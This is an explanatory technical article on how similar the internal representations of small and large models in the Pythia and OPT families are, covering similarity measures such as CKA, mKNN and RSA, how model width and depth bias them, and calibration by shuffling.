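# How similar the internal representations of small and large models in one family are

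## Model families, sizes and internal representations

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each possible next word or word fragment is. Its size is its number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. Developers often train one design at several sizes and release the results together as a model family. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (Brown, Godfrey and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "scaling family" for networks with similar components that vary in width, depth or both.

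Larger models in a family generally predict text better than smaller ones, but their internal representations may still be similar. These representations are the vectors a model computes on the way to its prediction, and researchers compare them by giving two models the same text. The similarity matters because much research on how language models work uses small models, which take less compute to run, and its conclusions apply to large models only if the two are similar enough internally.

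### From a text to a matrix

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or parts of words) and looks up a vector for each token in an embedding table. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to a token's vector instead of replacing it, so each token has one running vector throughout the network. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. This view of the network goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

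For a text of T tokens and vectors of length D, the stream is a matrix x with T rows and D columns. Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery (2024), in *Tending Towards Stability*, write the work of one layer as two additions:

x′ = x + Attention(x)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that transforms each token's vector separately. The equations leave out some normalisation steps, and designs vary. For example, the Pythia models described below compute attention and the MLP from the same x and add the outputs together. After the last layer, a final matrix turns each token's vector into a score for each possible next token.

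The length D is the model's width, and the number of layers is its depth. Since depth differs between sizes, researchers often locate a layer by its relative depth, which is its position divided by the number of layers. Layer 6 of 12 and layer 16 of 32 both sit at relative depth 0.5.

A comparison starts from the stream at one chosen layer. Brown and colleagues ran sequences of 1,024 tokens through each model and recorded the stream after every layer, which gives a matrix of 1,024 rows for each layer. The number of columns equals the model's width, for example 512 in a small model and 4,096 in a larger one. Row 300 belongs to the same token in both matrices, but the columns don't correspond. Other designs use a single row for each text, such as the vector of its last token, and may give different results.

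### Pythia and OPT

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, built the Pythia suite for comparing models across size and training time. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) describe eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They trained every model on the Pile, a public collection of mostly English text, using the same roughly 300 billion tokens in the same order, in batches of about 2 million. They saved 154 checkpoints (snapshots of the parameters) per model. They also trained a second copy of the suite on a version of the Pile without near-duplicates. That version has only 207 billion tokens, so training went through it about one and a half times. Brown and colleagues used this second copy.

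| Model | Parameters outside the embedding tables | Layers | Width | Peak learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 19 million | 6 | 512 | 0.00100 |
| 160M | 85 million | 12 | 768 | 0.00060 |
| 410M | 302 million | 24 | 1,024 | 0.00030 |
| 1B | 806 million | 16 | 2,048 | 0.00030 |
| 1.4B | 1.2 billion | 24 | 2,048 | 0.00020 |
| 2.8B | 2.5 billion | 32 | 2,560 | 0.00016 |
| 6.9B | 6.4 billion | 32 | 4,096 | 0.00012 |
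| 12B | 11.3 billion | 36 | 5,120 | 0.00012 |

Width, depth and the learning rate (the size of the steps taken in training) therefore all vary with model size across the suite. The 1B model is wider than the 410M model but has eight fewer layers, so depth does not rise steadily with size. A few pairs of models nearly isolate one factor. The 410M and 1.4B models both have 24 layers, but the larger is twice as wide. The 1B and 1.4B models have the same width but different depths. The learning rate still differs within these pairs.

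A model's name can also be a misleading guide to its size. Roughly three quarters of the 70M model's parameters are in the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back, and Biderman and colleagues recommend leaving those tables out when measuring size. Models trained on the same amount of data are also not necessarily equally well trained. Three hundred billion tokens is more than 4,000 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and about 25 for the largest, and Diehl Martinez and colleagues found that the layers of larger Pythia models settle earlier in training.

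Early papers on the Pythia suite need some care because EleutherAI renamed the models in January 2023 (19M became 70M, and 125M became 160M) and replaced them with retrained versions in March 2023. It retrained them because batch sizes and learning-rate schedules had differed between sizes. The company Conjecture used the old names, and its *Basic facts about language models during training* includes a warning about the schedules, though the Pythia team thought the schedules were unlikely to change the findings.

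OPT, from Meta AI, covers a wider range of sizes with looser controls. In *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) trained models from 125 million to 175 billion parameters on a corpus of about 180 billion tokens that combines news, books, Reddit threads and parts of the Pile. The smallest has 12 layers and a width of 768, and the largest has 96 layers and a width of 12,288. Batch size ranges from half a million to 4 million tokens and does not always increase with model size. When the 175B model's loss (the prediction error that training reduces) diverged, the team went back to an earlier checkpoint and lowered the learning rate, and for a time it tried a different optimiser. A difference between the 175B model and the rest of the family may come from any of these variations in training.

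OPT's 125M and 6.7B models have the same number of layers and the same width as Pythia's 160M and 6.9B models, but were trained on different data. A pattern that appears in both suites is therefore less likely to be a quirk of one training recipe. Later families such as Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and Google's Gemma 2 are more capable, but Pythia is still used because its data and checkpoints are open.

### Why coordinates do not line up

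Comparing two models' residual streams coordinate by coordinate does not work, even when the streams have the same width. When the widths differ, some coordinates have no counterpart, since a vector of length 512 has no coordinate 513.

Suppose a two-dimensional representation gives one input the vector (1, 0) and another the vector (0, 1). Rotating the space by 45 degrees changes these to about (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Every coordinate has changed, but the vectors' lengths, the distance between them and the angle between them have not. If a later layer multiplied the original vector h by a matrix W, it can instead multiply the rotated vector Rh by WRᵀ. Since RᵀR is the identity matrix, the result is still Wh, and the network computes the same function as before.

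In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) replaced a transformer's normalisation step with one that treats all directions alike, then applied a random rotation to every matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream. The loss changed by much less than it differs between two training runs with different random seeds. Nothing therefore makes two training runs of the same design arrive at the same coordinates, so a useful similarity score should ignore rotations.

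Trained models do favour some coordinates, however. In a model of width 1,280, Elhage and colleagues found 20 to 60 coordinates with extreme values at a typical layer. They tentatively attribute this to Adam, the usual optimiser, which rescales the update to each parameter separately. Models trained with random rotations built into them performed just as well, so the preference seems to be a side effect of training rather than something the network needs. Conjecture also found such outliers in Pythia. They were weak in the first layers, strong through the middle and faded at the end, and they were much larger in the 160M model than in a smaller one. A few of these outliers can dominate a score meant to describe the whole vector.

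The MLP in each layer, by contrast, applies a nonlinear function to each of its internal coordinates separately. Rotating these coordinates would therefore change what the network computes, which makes it more reasonable to call them "neurons". Their order is still arbitrary, because swapping two neurons along with their incoming and outgoing weights leaves the model's output unchanged. Many neurons also respond to several unrelated things, so a neuron in one model may have no single counterpart in another.

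### Features and superposition

A common explanation for such mixed neurons is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap. A feature here is a property of the input, such as a particular name or a kind of clause, that the network represents as a direction in its activation space. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated the effect in very small networks. One network was trained to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When all the features were active most of the time, it kept the two most important and dropped the other three. It stored additional features, in overlapping directions, when each feature was rarely active. The overlap causes some interference, but rare features are seldom active at the same time, and a nonlinear step can filter out small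 errors.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for undoing this packing. It is a separate small network, which researchers train on the activations of a finished model. It rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Here b is a constant vector, the d's are the dictionary's directions, and almost all of the strengths a are zero for any one token. Training penalises both reconstruction error and the use of many directions at once. Each direction, together with the inputs on which it is active, counts as one feature. Features from models of different widths have different numbers of components, but we can still compare them by checking whether they are active on the same tokens.

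Under superposition, a narrow model might represent much the same features as a wide one in the same family, with more overlap and noise, or it might represent only the more important ones. Elhage and colleagues suggest that a small network can noisily simulate a larger, sparser one, which favours the first possibility. However, their evidence comes from synthetic data, and they say it is unclear how much of it generalises to real networks.

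### What "more similar with scale" can mean

Researchers repeatedly ask three questions about this subject: whether the larger models in a family resemble each other more than the smaller ones do, whether the features that SAEs find at one size also appear at another, and whether a small model corresponds to the early layers of a large one or to a coarser version of the whole model.

A claim that similarity grows with scale can rest on different comparisons, which are easy to confuse. A researcher can compare the similarity between two large models, such as 1.4B and 6.9B, with the similarity between two small ones, such as 70M and 160M. She can also compare every other size with the largest model, as Brown and colleagues did when they compared the 1B, 1.4B and 2.8B models with the 6.9B. Or she can ask whether neighbouring sizes are more alike than distant ones.

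Similarity scores that rise as models approach the size of the largest one are weak evidence that models converge as they grow. If similarity depended only on the ratio between two models' sizes, scores against the 6.9B model would still climb steadily from 70M to 2.8B, and models close in size would score higher than models far apart. But two large models would be no more alike than two small ones with the same size ratio. Testing for convergence therefore requires comparing large pairs and small pairs with about the same ratio. Excluding the embedding tables, the 160M model is 4.5 times the size of the 70M, and the 6.9B is 5.3 times the size of the 1.4B, which makes a reasonable match. The 6.9B is only 2.6 times the size of the 2.8B, so that pair would start with an advantage, and the 2.8B model also has an irregular architecture. Even a well-matched comparison can mislead if the score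 itself shifts with width.

### One training run per size

Most model suites, including the original Pythia, contain only one training run per size. The initial parameters and the order of the training data are random, so two runs at the same size produce different models. Some of any difference between the internal representations of the 410M and 1B models would probably also appear between two 410M models, but measuring how much requires more than one run per size.

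van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, supply the missing repeats. They trained nine further runs at each of five sizes (14M, 31M, 70M, 160M and 410M), which with the existing runs makes ten per size and fifty in all. Each new seed changes both the initial parameters and the way documents are shuffled and packed into training sequences.

Overall accuracy was mostly stable across seeds, but individual answers were less stable. On multiple-choice tests, agreement between runs of the same size settled at about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two of the ten 410M runs had sudden spikes in the loss and unusually low final accuracy. If one of those had been the only 410M model in the suite, a researcher might have mistaken its oddities for an effect of size.

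Van der Wal and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the models' representations for seven tasks, such as tagging parts of speech and judging sentiment. The results varied little between seeds, and they changed over training in almost the same way at every size (classification scores had an average correlation of 0.99). This is good evidence that the runs encode similar linguistic information, but weaker evidence that they arrange it in the same way, because quite different arrangements can support equally good classifiers. The study also includes a geometric measure, but it compares each run with its own earlier checkpoints, not with other seeds.

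The released models include ten runs at each size, which give 45 pairs of same-size models. The similarity within these pairs is the baseline for comparing different sizes. Only a score below that baseline, for example between a 160M and a 410M model, might reflect an effect of size. The same pairs are also the cleanest way to test whether large models are more alike than small ones, for example by comparing the similarity of two 410M runs with that of two 14M runs.

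PolyPythias has two limits as a baseline. First, its seeds of the same size had different training sequences, whereas the original Pythia models had identical sequences at every size, so the baseline includes a source of difference that the original cross-size pairs lack. Second, the suite stops at 410M parameters because of cost. Van der Wal and colleagues mention ten runs at 7 billion parameters by another team, but the checkpoints were not public. The variation between runs of the billion-parameter Pythia models can therefore only be guessed from smaller ones, and 410M, the largest size with repeated runs, was also the only size with runs that failed.

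## How similarity is scored, and how model size distorts the score

A similarity score reduces two models' activation matrices for the same inputs to a single number. Common scores include centered kernel alignment (CKA), mutual k-nearest neighbours (mKNN) and representational similarity analysis (RSA). They capture different aspects of a representation, and CKA in its usual form gives wider models higher scores even when their representations are unrelated.

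### CKA, mKNN and RSA

Let X be the matrix from one model, with n rows (one per input) and d_x columns, and let Y be the matrix from the other, with n rows and d_y columns. Subtract the mean from every column. Linear CKA is then

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator grows when coordinates of one model vary together with coordinates of the other, and the denominator keeps the result between 0 and 1.

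CKA can also be computed by comparing inputs instead of coordinates. It is the cosine of the angle between two tables, one containing the inner product of every pair of rows in X and the other containing the same for Y. The score is high when pairs of inputs with a large inner product in one model also have a large inner product in the other. Rotating either model's representations or changing their overall scale doesn't affect the score. Inputs far from the average have long vectors, which produce the largest inner products, so these inputs affect the score most, and fine distinctions among ordinary inputs hardly affect it.

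mKNN uses only each input's closest neighbours. If N_X(i) is the set of the k inputs nearest to input i in X, then

mKNN(X, Y) = (1/n) · Σᵢ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

The score is the average share of an input's nearest neighbours that the two models have in common. It does not measure how far away the neighbours are or how the inputs outside each neighbourhood are arranged.

Suppose half of 1,024 inputs are English prose and half are computer code, and both models separate the two groups widely but arrange the inputs within each group in unrelated ways. CKA will be close to 1, because the gap between the groups dominates the inner products. mKNN with k = 10 will be only about 0.02, the level expected by chance within a group of 512. Conversely, if the inputs form many small clusters, and both models arrange the inputs within each cluster the same way but place the clusters differently, mKNN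 can be 1 while CKA is much lower.

RSA starts from a table D of dissimilarities between all pairs of inputs, and asks whether the two models put the pairs in the same order:

RSA(X, Y) = Spearman correlation of D_X(i, j) and D_Y(i, j) over all pairs i < j

A Spearman correlation uses only ranks, so RSA ignores how much more dissimilar one pair is than another. RSA also weights every pair equally, and because very few of the 523,776 pairs among 1,024 inputs are close neighbours, the score mostly reflects the broad layout. Rotating the space does not affect RSA if dissimilarity is measured by Euclidean or cosine distance, but it does with the popular correlation distance, which first subtracts each vector's average over its own coordinates.

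The choice of measure can change the conclusion. *Towards Measuring Representational Similarity of Large Language Models* (Klabunde, Ben Amor and colleagues, 2023) compared 11 models of about 7 billion parameters from different developers, using four measures that all ignore rotation and scale. On commonsense questions, the patterns of similarity from different measures had an average rank correlation of only 0.35, and Falcon stood out on two measures but not on the other two. Agreement was better on programming prompts, at 0.65. The inputs mattered too, since the patterns for commonsense questions and for programming had an average correlation of 0.34. Some earlier studies, including that of Brown and colleagues, failed to find matching layers, which *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) likewise attributes to the measure they used.

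### Width raises CKA

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two ways in which model size distorts similarity scores. One comes from width. Suppose X and Y are unrelated, and that within each of them the coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance 1 (statisticians call such data isotropic). The cross-covariance matrix C = XᵀY/(n − 1) records how each coordinate of X varies with each coordinate of Y. With unlimited data every entry would be zero. With n inputs each entry misses zero by a small random amount, and its square averages 1/(n − 1). Squares cannot cancel, so the errors add up over all d_x·d_y entries:

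expected ‖C‖² = d_x·d_y / (n − 1)

The denominator of CKA also grows with width, but more slowly, so it does not cancel this effect. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for the CKA of unrelated random matrices:

CKA ≈ √[ d_x/(d_x + n + 1) · d_y/(d_y + n + 1) ]

When both models have width d, this is close to d/(n + d). For unrelated Gaussian data, the approximation gives the following values at the widths of the 70M and 6.9B Pythia models.

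| Widths compared | CKA with 1,024 inputs | CKA with 100,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 512 and 512 | 0.33 | 0.005 |
| 512 and 4,096 | 0.52 | 0.014 |
| 4,096 and 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.039 |

With 1,024 inputs, two wide models can score 0.80 even if their representations are unrelated. Choosing pairs with similar size ratios does not prevent this distortion. Without embedding tables, the 160M model is 4.5 times the size of the 70M, and the 6.9B is 5.3 times the size of the 1.4B, but the smaller pair would score about 0.38 by chance and the larger pair about 0.73. A researcher who used these pairs to test for convergence could find a large rise in similarity that came entirely from width. Using many more inputs nearly removes the problem. This is practical for linear CKA because the dimensions of the matrices in the first formula depend only on the models' widths, not on the number of inputs.

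The chance level of mKNN does not depend on width. If the two sets of neighbours are unrelated, each neighbour in one model has a probability of k/(n − 1) of being a neighbour in the other, so the expected score is also k/(n − 1). With k = 10, this is about 0.01 for 1,024 inputs and 0.0001 for 100,000. mKNN scores do depend on the number of inputs, because ten neighbours are the closest 1 percent of 1,024 inputs but the closest 0.01 percent of 100,000, and matching the closest 0.01 percent is a much stricter test.

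RSA also did well in Gröger and colleagues' simulations. Its average score for unrelated data stayed near zero at every width, because the rank correlation between unrelated orderings averages zero.

Width also inflates CKA when two models really are similar. Gröger and colleagues prove that, for vectors that mix a shared signal with separate noise, raw CKA approaches 1 as width grows at a fixed number of inputs, whatever the true similarity. In a very wide space, independent random vectors have nearly equal lengths and are nearly at right angles, so all inputs are about equally far apart in both models and the two tables of inner products become almost identical. For a true CKA of 0.25 and 1,024 inputs, an approximate calculation gives a raw score of 0.50 at width 512 and 0.85 at width 4,096.

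### Why real activations depart from the formula

The variance of real activations is concentrated along a few directions, so the number of columns overstates how many dimensions matter. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, measure the effective number with the participation ratio

γ = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

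where the λ's are the variances along the representation's principal directions. If all d variances are equal, γ = d. If one direction has half the total variance and the other 4,095 share the rest equally, γ is only about 4.

For Gaussian data, γ roughly replaces d in the approximation for chance CKA. The representation with γ = 4 would then have a chance score of about 0.004 with 1,024 inputs, instead of 0.80. Since γ never exceeds d, the figures in the table are the worst case for independent inputs.

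However, a CKA score can be uninformative even when its chance level is low. When half the variance lies in one direction, CKA mostly measures whether the other model has a matching direction. The extreme coordinates of trained transformers can concentrate variance in this way. Their strength varies between Pythia models, so γ may not rise steadily with model size.

Dependence between inputs pushes the chance level back up. Tokens from one text share a topic and style, so 1,024 of them contain less independent information than one token from each of 1,024 texts. This makes the effective n smaller than the number of rows.

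Width still matters in real networks. Gröger and colleagues compared vision models within two families, using the same 1,024 images. The models in each family share training data and an objective but differ in width. Pairs with a greater total width tended to need a higher CKA score to count as better than chance (correlation 0.88). Neither width nor a simple formula gives the exact chance level for a particular pair, so researchers have to compute it from the pair's activations.

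### Depth raises the best score

Researchers often don't know in advance which layers of two models correspond. Many therefore compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. If the models have L_A and L_B layers, the reported score is the highest of M = L_A·L_B scores, and the highest of many chance scores is higher than a typical one.

Let μ be the average chance score and σ a measure of how much chance scores vary. Gröger and colleagues show that the expected maximum is at most

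μ + 3σ√(log M)

This limit holds even if the scores are not independent. Two 6-layer models have 36 layer pairs and two 32-layer models have 1,024, so √(log M) rises from 1.9 to 2.6 and the possible inflation grows by about 40 percent. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, the maximum would be about 2.0σ above the average for 36 pairs and 3.1σ for 1,024, by a standard approximation. The real inflation is probably lower, because neighbouring layers of a transformer are similar, which reduces the effective number of comparisons.

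The size of this effect depends on σ. For mKNN with k = 10 and 1,024 inputs, σ is about 0.001 if the inputs contribute independently, so the best chance score would be about 0.012 for the shallow pair and 0.013 for the deep one. This difference is small compared with the effect of width on CKA, but it grows when there are fewer inputs or when the inputs depend on each other. Larger models are usually both wider and deeper, so the two distortions add up for CKA.

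### Calibration by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues correct both distortions by measuring the chance level for each comparison. Shuffling the rows of Y breaks the match between its inputs and those of X but leaves Y's width, its variances and its outliers as they were, so the score that remains is due to chance. To calibrate the score for one pair of layers, they proceed as follows:

1. Compute the score for the correctly matched rows.
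2. Shuffle the rows of Y and compute the score again. Repeat this K times, for example 200.
3. Put the real score and the K shuffled scores in order, and take the value 95 percent of the way up as the threshold τ. With K = 200, this is the 191st of 201 scores.
4. Rescale the real score s so that the threshold becomes 0 and perfect similarity stays at 1: calibrated score = (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ.

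The share of scores in the combined list that are at least as high as the real one also gives a p-value.

In the example with a true CKA of 0.25, the raw scores were 0.50 at width 512 and 0.85 at width 4,096. The thresholds would be close to 0.33 and 0.80. Rescaling gives (0.50 − 0.33)/0.67 and (0.85 − 0.80)/0.20. Both are about 0.25, so the two pairs now correctly appear equally similar.

The highest score across all layer pairs needs its own threshold, because picking the highest inflates the result even if each pair is calibrated separately. In each repetition, the researcher applies one shuffle to every layer of the second model, recomputes the score for every layer pair and records the highest. The researcher then sets the threshold from these recorded maxima. Using the same shuffle for every layer preserves the relationships between layers, so the shuffled scores have the same kind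 of dependence as the real ones.

Gröger and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data with known answers. They generated unrelated matrices with 128 to 4,096 inputs and widths from 128 to 2,048, drawing the values from a normal distribution and from distributions with more extreme values. Raw CKA rose with the ratio of width to inputs, while the calibrated score stayed at zero. The false detection rate stayed at or below the intended 5 percent. When they added a shared signal, the method detected it more often as the signal grew stronger. In another test, they added enough noise to make a shared signal undetectable. Raw scores stayed at about 0.4 to 0.6, while calibrated scores fell nearly to zero.

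To test the effect of depth, they built pairs of unrelated synthetic models with 2 to 128 layers, each with eight times as many dimensions as inputs. The maximum CKA score rose with the number of layers, even when each score was calibrated separately, but not when the maximum itself was calibrated. When they applied the method to published comparisons of image and language models, most of the rise in CKA with scale disappeared, but the rise in mKNN remained.

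The shuffles add little computing time, because the tables of inner products or neighbours are computed only once and each shuffle just reorders them. On an older graphics card, 200 shuffles added 20 milliseconds per layer pair for linear CKA and 52 milliseconds for mKNN.

The method assumes that all rows are interchangeable when the two models are unrelated, but tokens from the same text are not interchangeable. If both models' representations encode only which text a token comes from, a full shuffle destroys that agreement, and the models appear more similar than chance. Gröger and colleagues recommend restricted shuffles in such cases, for example within each group of related inputs. The threshold also sets weak but real similarity to zero. A positive calibrated score shows only that two models share something. Separating an effect of size from ordinary variation between training runs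 still requires repeated runs, such as those of van der Wal and colleagues.

### Debiased CKA and what it leaves uncorrected

An older correction applies to CKA alone. In the table of inner products, each diagonal entry is the inner product of an input with itself, which is its squared length. These entries are positive in every model, so they add to the score whether or not the models agree about anything, and their contribution grows with width. Debiased CKA sets the diagonals to zero. If K and L are the two tables with zero diagonals, it uses

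U(K, L) = [ tr(KL) + sum(K)·sum(L)/((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2·sum(KL)/(n − 2) ] / (n(n − 3))

where tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix and sum adds up all its entries. Debiased CKA is U(K, L) / √(U(K, K)·U(L, L)). It is close to zero for unrelated data and can be slightly negative.

Murphy and colleagues compared a random matrix of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns with other random matrices that had between 10 and 250,000 columns. Ordinary CKA rose steeply with the number of columns, while debiased CKA stayed at zero. They also compared two image-recognition networks with brain recordings of people viewing the same images. Shuffling the images in the brain data barely changed ordinary CKA. Debiased CKA showed a small similarity for fMRI recordings and none for MEG when the images were in the correct order, and it was zero after shuffling. More recently, *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle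 (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) adopted debiased CKA as its main measure after finding that added noise could raise ordinary CKA.

In Gröger and colleagues' simulations, calibrated and debiased CKA agreed closely. Debiased CKA is simpler when a study compares fixed pairs of layers and doesn't need a significance test. But it does not correct for choosing the best pair of layers, and most other measures have no equivalent debiased version.

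Neither correction removes another possible effect of width, which Chun and colleagues studied in brain recordings. Because a recording covers only some of a region's neurons, debiased CKA underestimates the similarity of two regions. If both regions have participation ratio γ and the researcher records Q neurons from each, the score is about Q/(Q + γ − 1) times its true value.

The same mathematics may apply to superposition. Suppose two models represent the same 1,000 independent and equally important features, and each coordinate of their residual streams is a random mixture of those features. By this formula, debiased CKA would be about 0.34 if both models had width 512 and 0.80 if both had width 4,096. Neither more inputs nor calibration would change this. The wide models really are more alike in geometry, because their features interfere less, but the features are the same at both widths.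 Real features are neither equally important nor randomly mixed, so the example shows only that CKA can rise without the models having more features in common.

Chun and colleagues offer an estimator that corrects for the missing neurons as well as the limited inputs, but it does not correct for width in every case. In simulations by Gröger and colleagues, it stayed close to its maximum whenever there was a real shared signal, far above the calibrated and debiased scores.

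### Similar representations and similar behaviour

Even an accurate similarity score does not show whether two models behave alike. In *Comparing Representational and Functional Similarity in Small Transformer Language Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers of different sizes, from different random starting points, on an artificial language with a hierarchical structure. They tested whether models with similar representations also made similar predictions, including on new kinds of sentences. The models did not always do so, and the result depended on which representation was compared.

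A network may not use everything it represents. *Does Representation Similarity Capture Function Similarity?* describes experiments that disabled parts of networks and recorded how their representations and performance changed. Every similarity measure tested was more sensitive to the information a simple classifier could extract from a representation than to the network's own performance. CKA depends mainly on high-variance directions, so it can miss a change in a low-variance direction that the output relies on.

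Similar outputs also don't guarantee similar representations. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) proves, for a class of models that includes GPT-style language models, that two models can assign nearly the same probabilities to outputs and still have very different representations. The proof constructs such a pair, which shows that these models can exist but not how often training produces them.

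A later benchmark, *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), applies six tests to 24 similarity measures, using language, image and graph data. Two tests check whether models with less similar representations also differ more in accuracy or in individual predictions. The others check, for example, whether a measure can separate models trained on correct labels from models trained on random labels, or whether it rates neighbouring layers as more similar than distant ones.

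No measure did well throughout. CKA ranked first overall on language, eighth on images and eleventh on graphs. Despite ranking first on language, it had mixed results on BERT, a language model from 2018. Klabunde and colleagues trained ten versions of BERT to classify film reviews, varying only the random seed, and compared all 45 pairs. CKA had a correlation of 0.48 with differences in the models' predicted probabilities, and almost none (−0.06) with differences in accuracy. For predicted probabilities, RSA reached 0.44, a close relative of mKNN that also compares sets of nearest neighbours reached 0.54, and the best of the 24 measures reached 0.56. CKA was very good at ordering layers by distance (0.96) but poor at detecting which models had learned to rely on a misleading shortcut in the data.

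*From Layers to Networks* (2026), which uses the same benchmark to test new measures, also describes their performance as very task-dependent. The benchmark's language models are BERT, its variant ALBERT and the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2, all fine-tuned for classification. The tests that relate similarity to predictions compare only models that differ in random seed, so they don't show which measure best tracks behaviour when the models also differ in size.

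## Layer-by-layer comparisons within the Pythia family

In 2023, Brown and colleagues compared every layer of several Pythia models with every layer of the others. To their knowledge, nobody had done this for a family of language models before. The models had similar early layers, and most had similar middle layers too, but the middle layers of the 2.8B model did not match those of any other model.

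### Every layer against every layer

Brown and colleagues used every deduplicated Pythia model except the largest, the 12B. They ran sequences from the Pile through two models at a time and computed debiased CKA for every pair of layers, one from each model, which gives 512 scores for the 1B and 6.9B models. They averaged each score over 1,000 random sequences and published the results as heat maps without summary numbers, so readers can see which layers match but can only estimate how well.

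This design avoids both distortions that model size can cause. It uses a debiased estimator, which removes the inflation from width, and it does not select the best-matching pair of layers. But each score comes from the tokens of a single sequence, so it compares how two models arrange tokens within one context, not how they arrange different texts.

Brown and colleagues compared the layers of the 6.9B model with one another and found three groups: the first three layers, the next 28, and the last one. Similarity was high within groups and low between them. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) had described this kind of pattern in image-recognition networks and called it "block structure". The layers in a block still perform some computation, since each one in those image networks applied a nonlinear transformation to its input.

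The groups also appeared in comparisons between models of different sizes. The early layers of the 1B and 1.4B models matched the early layers of the 6.9B, and their middle layers matched its middle layers fairly well. Because the matches are between whole groups of layers, the maps give little information about which single layer of the 6.9B model corresponds to, for example, layer 8 of the 1B.

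There is less evidence for smaller models. Brown and colleagues state in their introduction that early layers are highly similar from 70M to 1B parameters, but their heat maps comparing different models include none smaller than 1B. For the 70M, 160M and 410M models, they show only comparisons between layers of the same model. In these maps, the layers within a model become more alike as size increases to 1B. They caution that width, depth and prediction accuracy increase together in Pythia, so any of them could be responsible.

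### Why early layers agree

Brown and colleagues suggest that early layers are alike because they all have to do the same job, detokenization. A tokenizer often splits text at points that don't match units of meaning, and neurons in early layers seem to recombine the pieces. Some respond strongly to compounds such as "birthday party". All Pythia models use the same tokenizer, so their early layers have the same pieces to recombine. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

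A simpler explanation is that early layers mostly record which token is at each position. Suppose two models had unrelated embedding tables, each of which gave every token a random vector of the same length. Within each model, two occurrences of "the" would still have identical vectors, and two different tokens would have nearly perpendicular ones. If one pair of positions in a hundred holds the same token, which is roughly right for English prose, debiased CKA would be about 0.96 at the widths of the 1B and 6.9B models. Calibrating the score against shuffled inputs would not remove this similarity, because shuffling also breaks the match between tokens. Because layers only add to the residual stream, some of this agreement should last through the first few layers. A comparison with a model that has random embeddings would show how much of the early similarity token identity explains.

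Comparing the embedding tables directly avoids the problem, because each token then counts only once. Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) did this for several sizes of GPT-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*. They sampled 20,000 tokens, computed the cosine similarity of every pair of tokens within each model, and measured how strongly these values correlated between models.

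Most models in the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families had high correlations, despite their different widths. The exceptions, including the 8B and 70B Llama 3 models, use one table to turn input tokens into vectors and another to score possible next tokens, while other models use a single table for both. Their output tables correlated well with those of other sizes, but their input tables did not. Correlations were also low between the three Gemma 2 sizes, and Lee and colleagues could not say why without knowing more about how Google trained them.

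A token's closest neighbours were more consistent across model sizes. Lee and colleagues approximated each token's vector as a weighted sum of its ten nearest neighbours and compared the weights between models. For most tokens the weights were similar, even in Gemma 2 and in the separate input tables of Llama 3. Models of different sizes can therefore place the same tokens close together even when their broader layouts differ. As a third measure, Lee and colleagues counted how many directions are needed to describe the region around each token. These counts correlated across sizes in GPT-2 and Llama 3 but again not in Gemma 2.

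Lee and colleagues did not study Pythia, which also has separate input and output tables. If Pythia behaves like the larger Llama 3 models, the broad layout of its input tables differs considerably between model sizes. The early-layer similarity would then have to come from repeated tokens or from what the first layers compute, and only the latter would support the detokenization account.

### Why the 2.8B model stands apart

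The 2.8B model had low similarity in its middle layers to the 1B, 1.4B and 6.9B models, although those three matched one another. Its first group also had only two layers, whereas theirs had three. Its performance would not have suggested these differences, since Brown and colleagues point out that accuracy on standard tests improves steadily with size across the suite.

Brown and colleagues suggest that the mismatch may come from the 2.8B model's attention heads. Width and depth do not explain it, because the 2.8B model is closer in width to the 6.9B than the 1B and 1.4B models are, and it has the same number of layers as the 6.9B. A transformer divides the attention step in each layer among several heads, each working with its own short vectors. In Pythia, the length of these vectors, called the head dimension, is the model's width divided by the number of heads. A quarter of each head's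 coordinates also carry information about token positions, and the number of these coordinates is called the rotary dimension.

| Model | Attention heads | Head dimension | Rotary dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 8 | 64 | 16 |
| 160M | 12 | 64 | 16 |
| 410M | 16 | 64 | 16 |
| 1B | 8 | 256 | 64 |
| 1.4B | 16 | 128 | 32 |
| **2.8B** | **32** | **80** | **20** |
| 6.9B | 32 | 128 | 32 |
| 12B | 40 | 128 | 32 |

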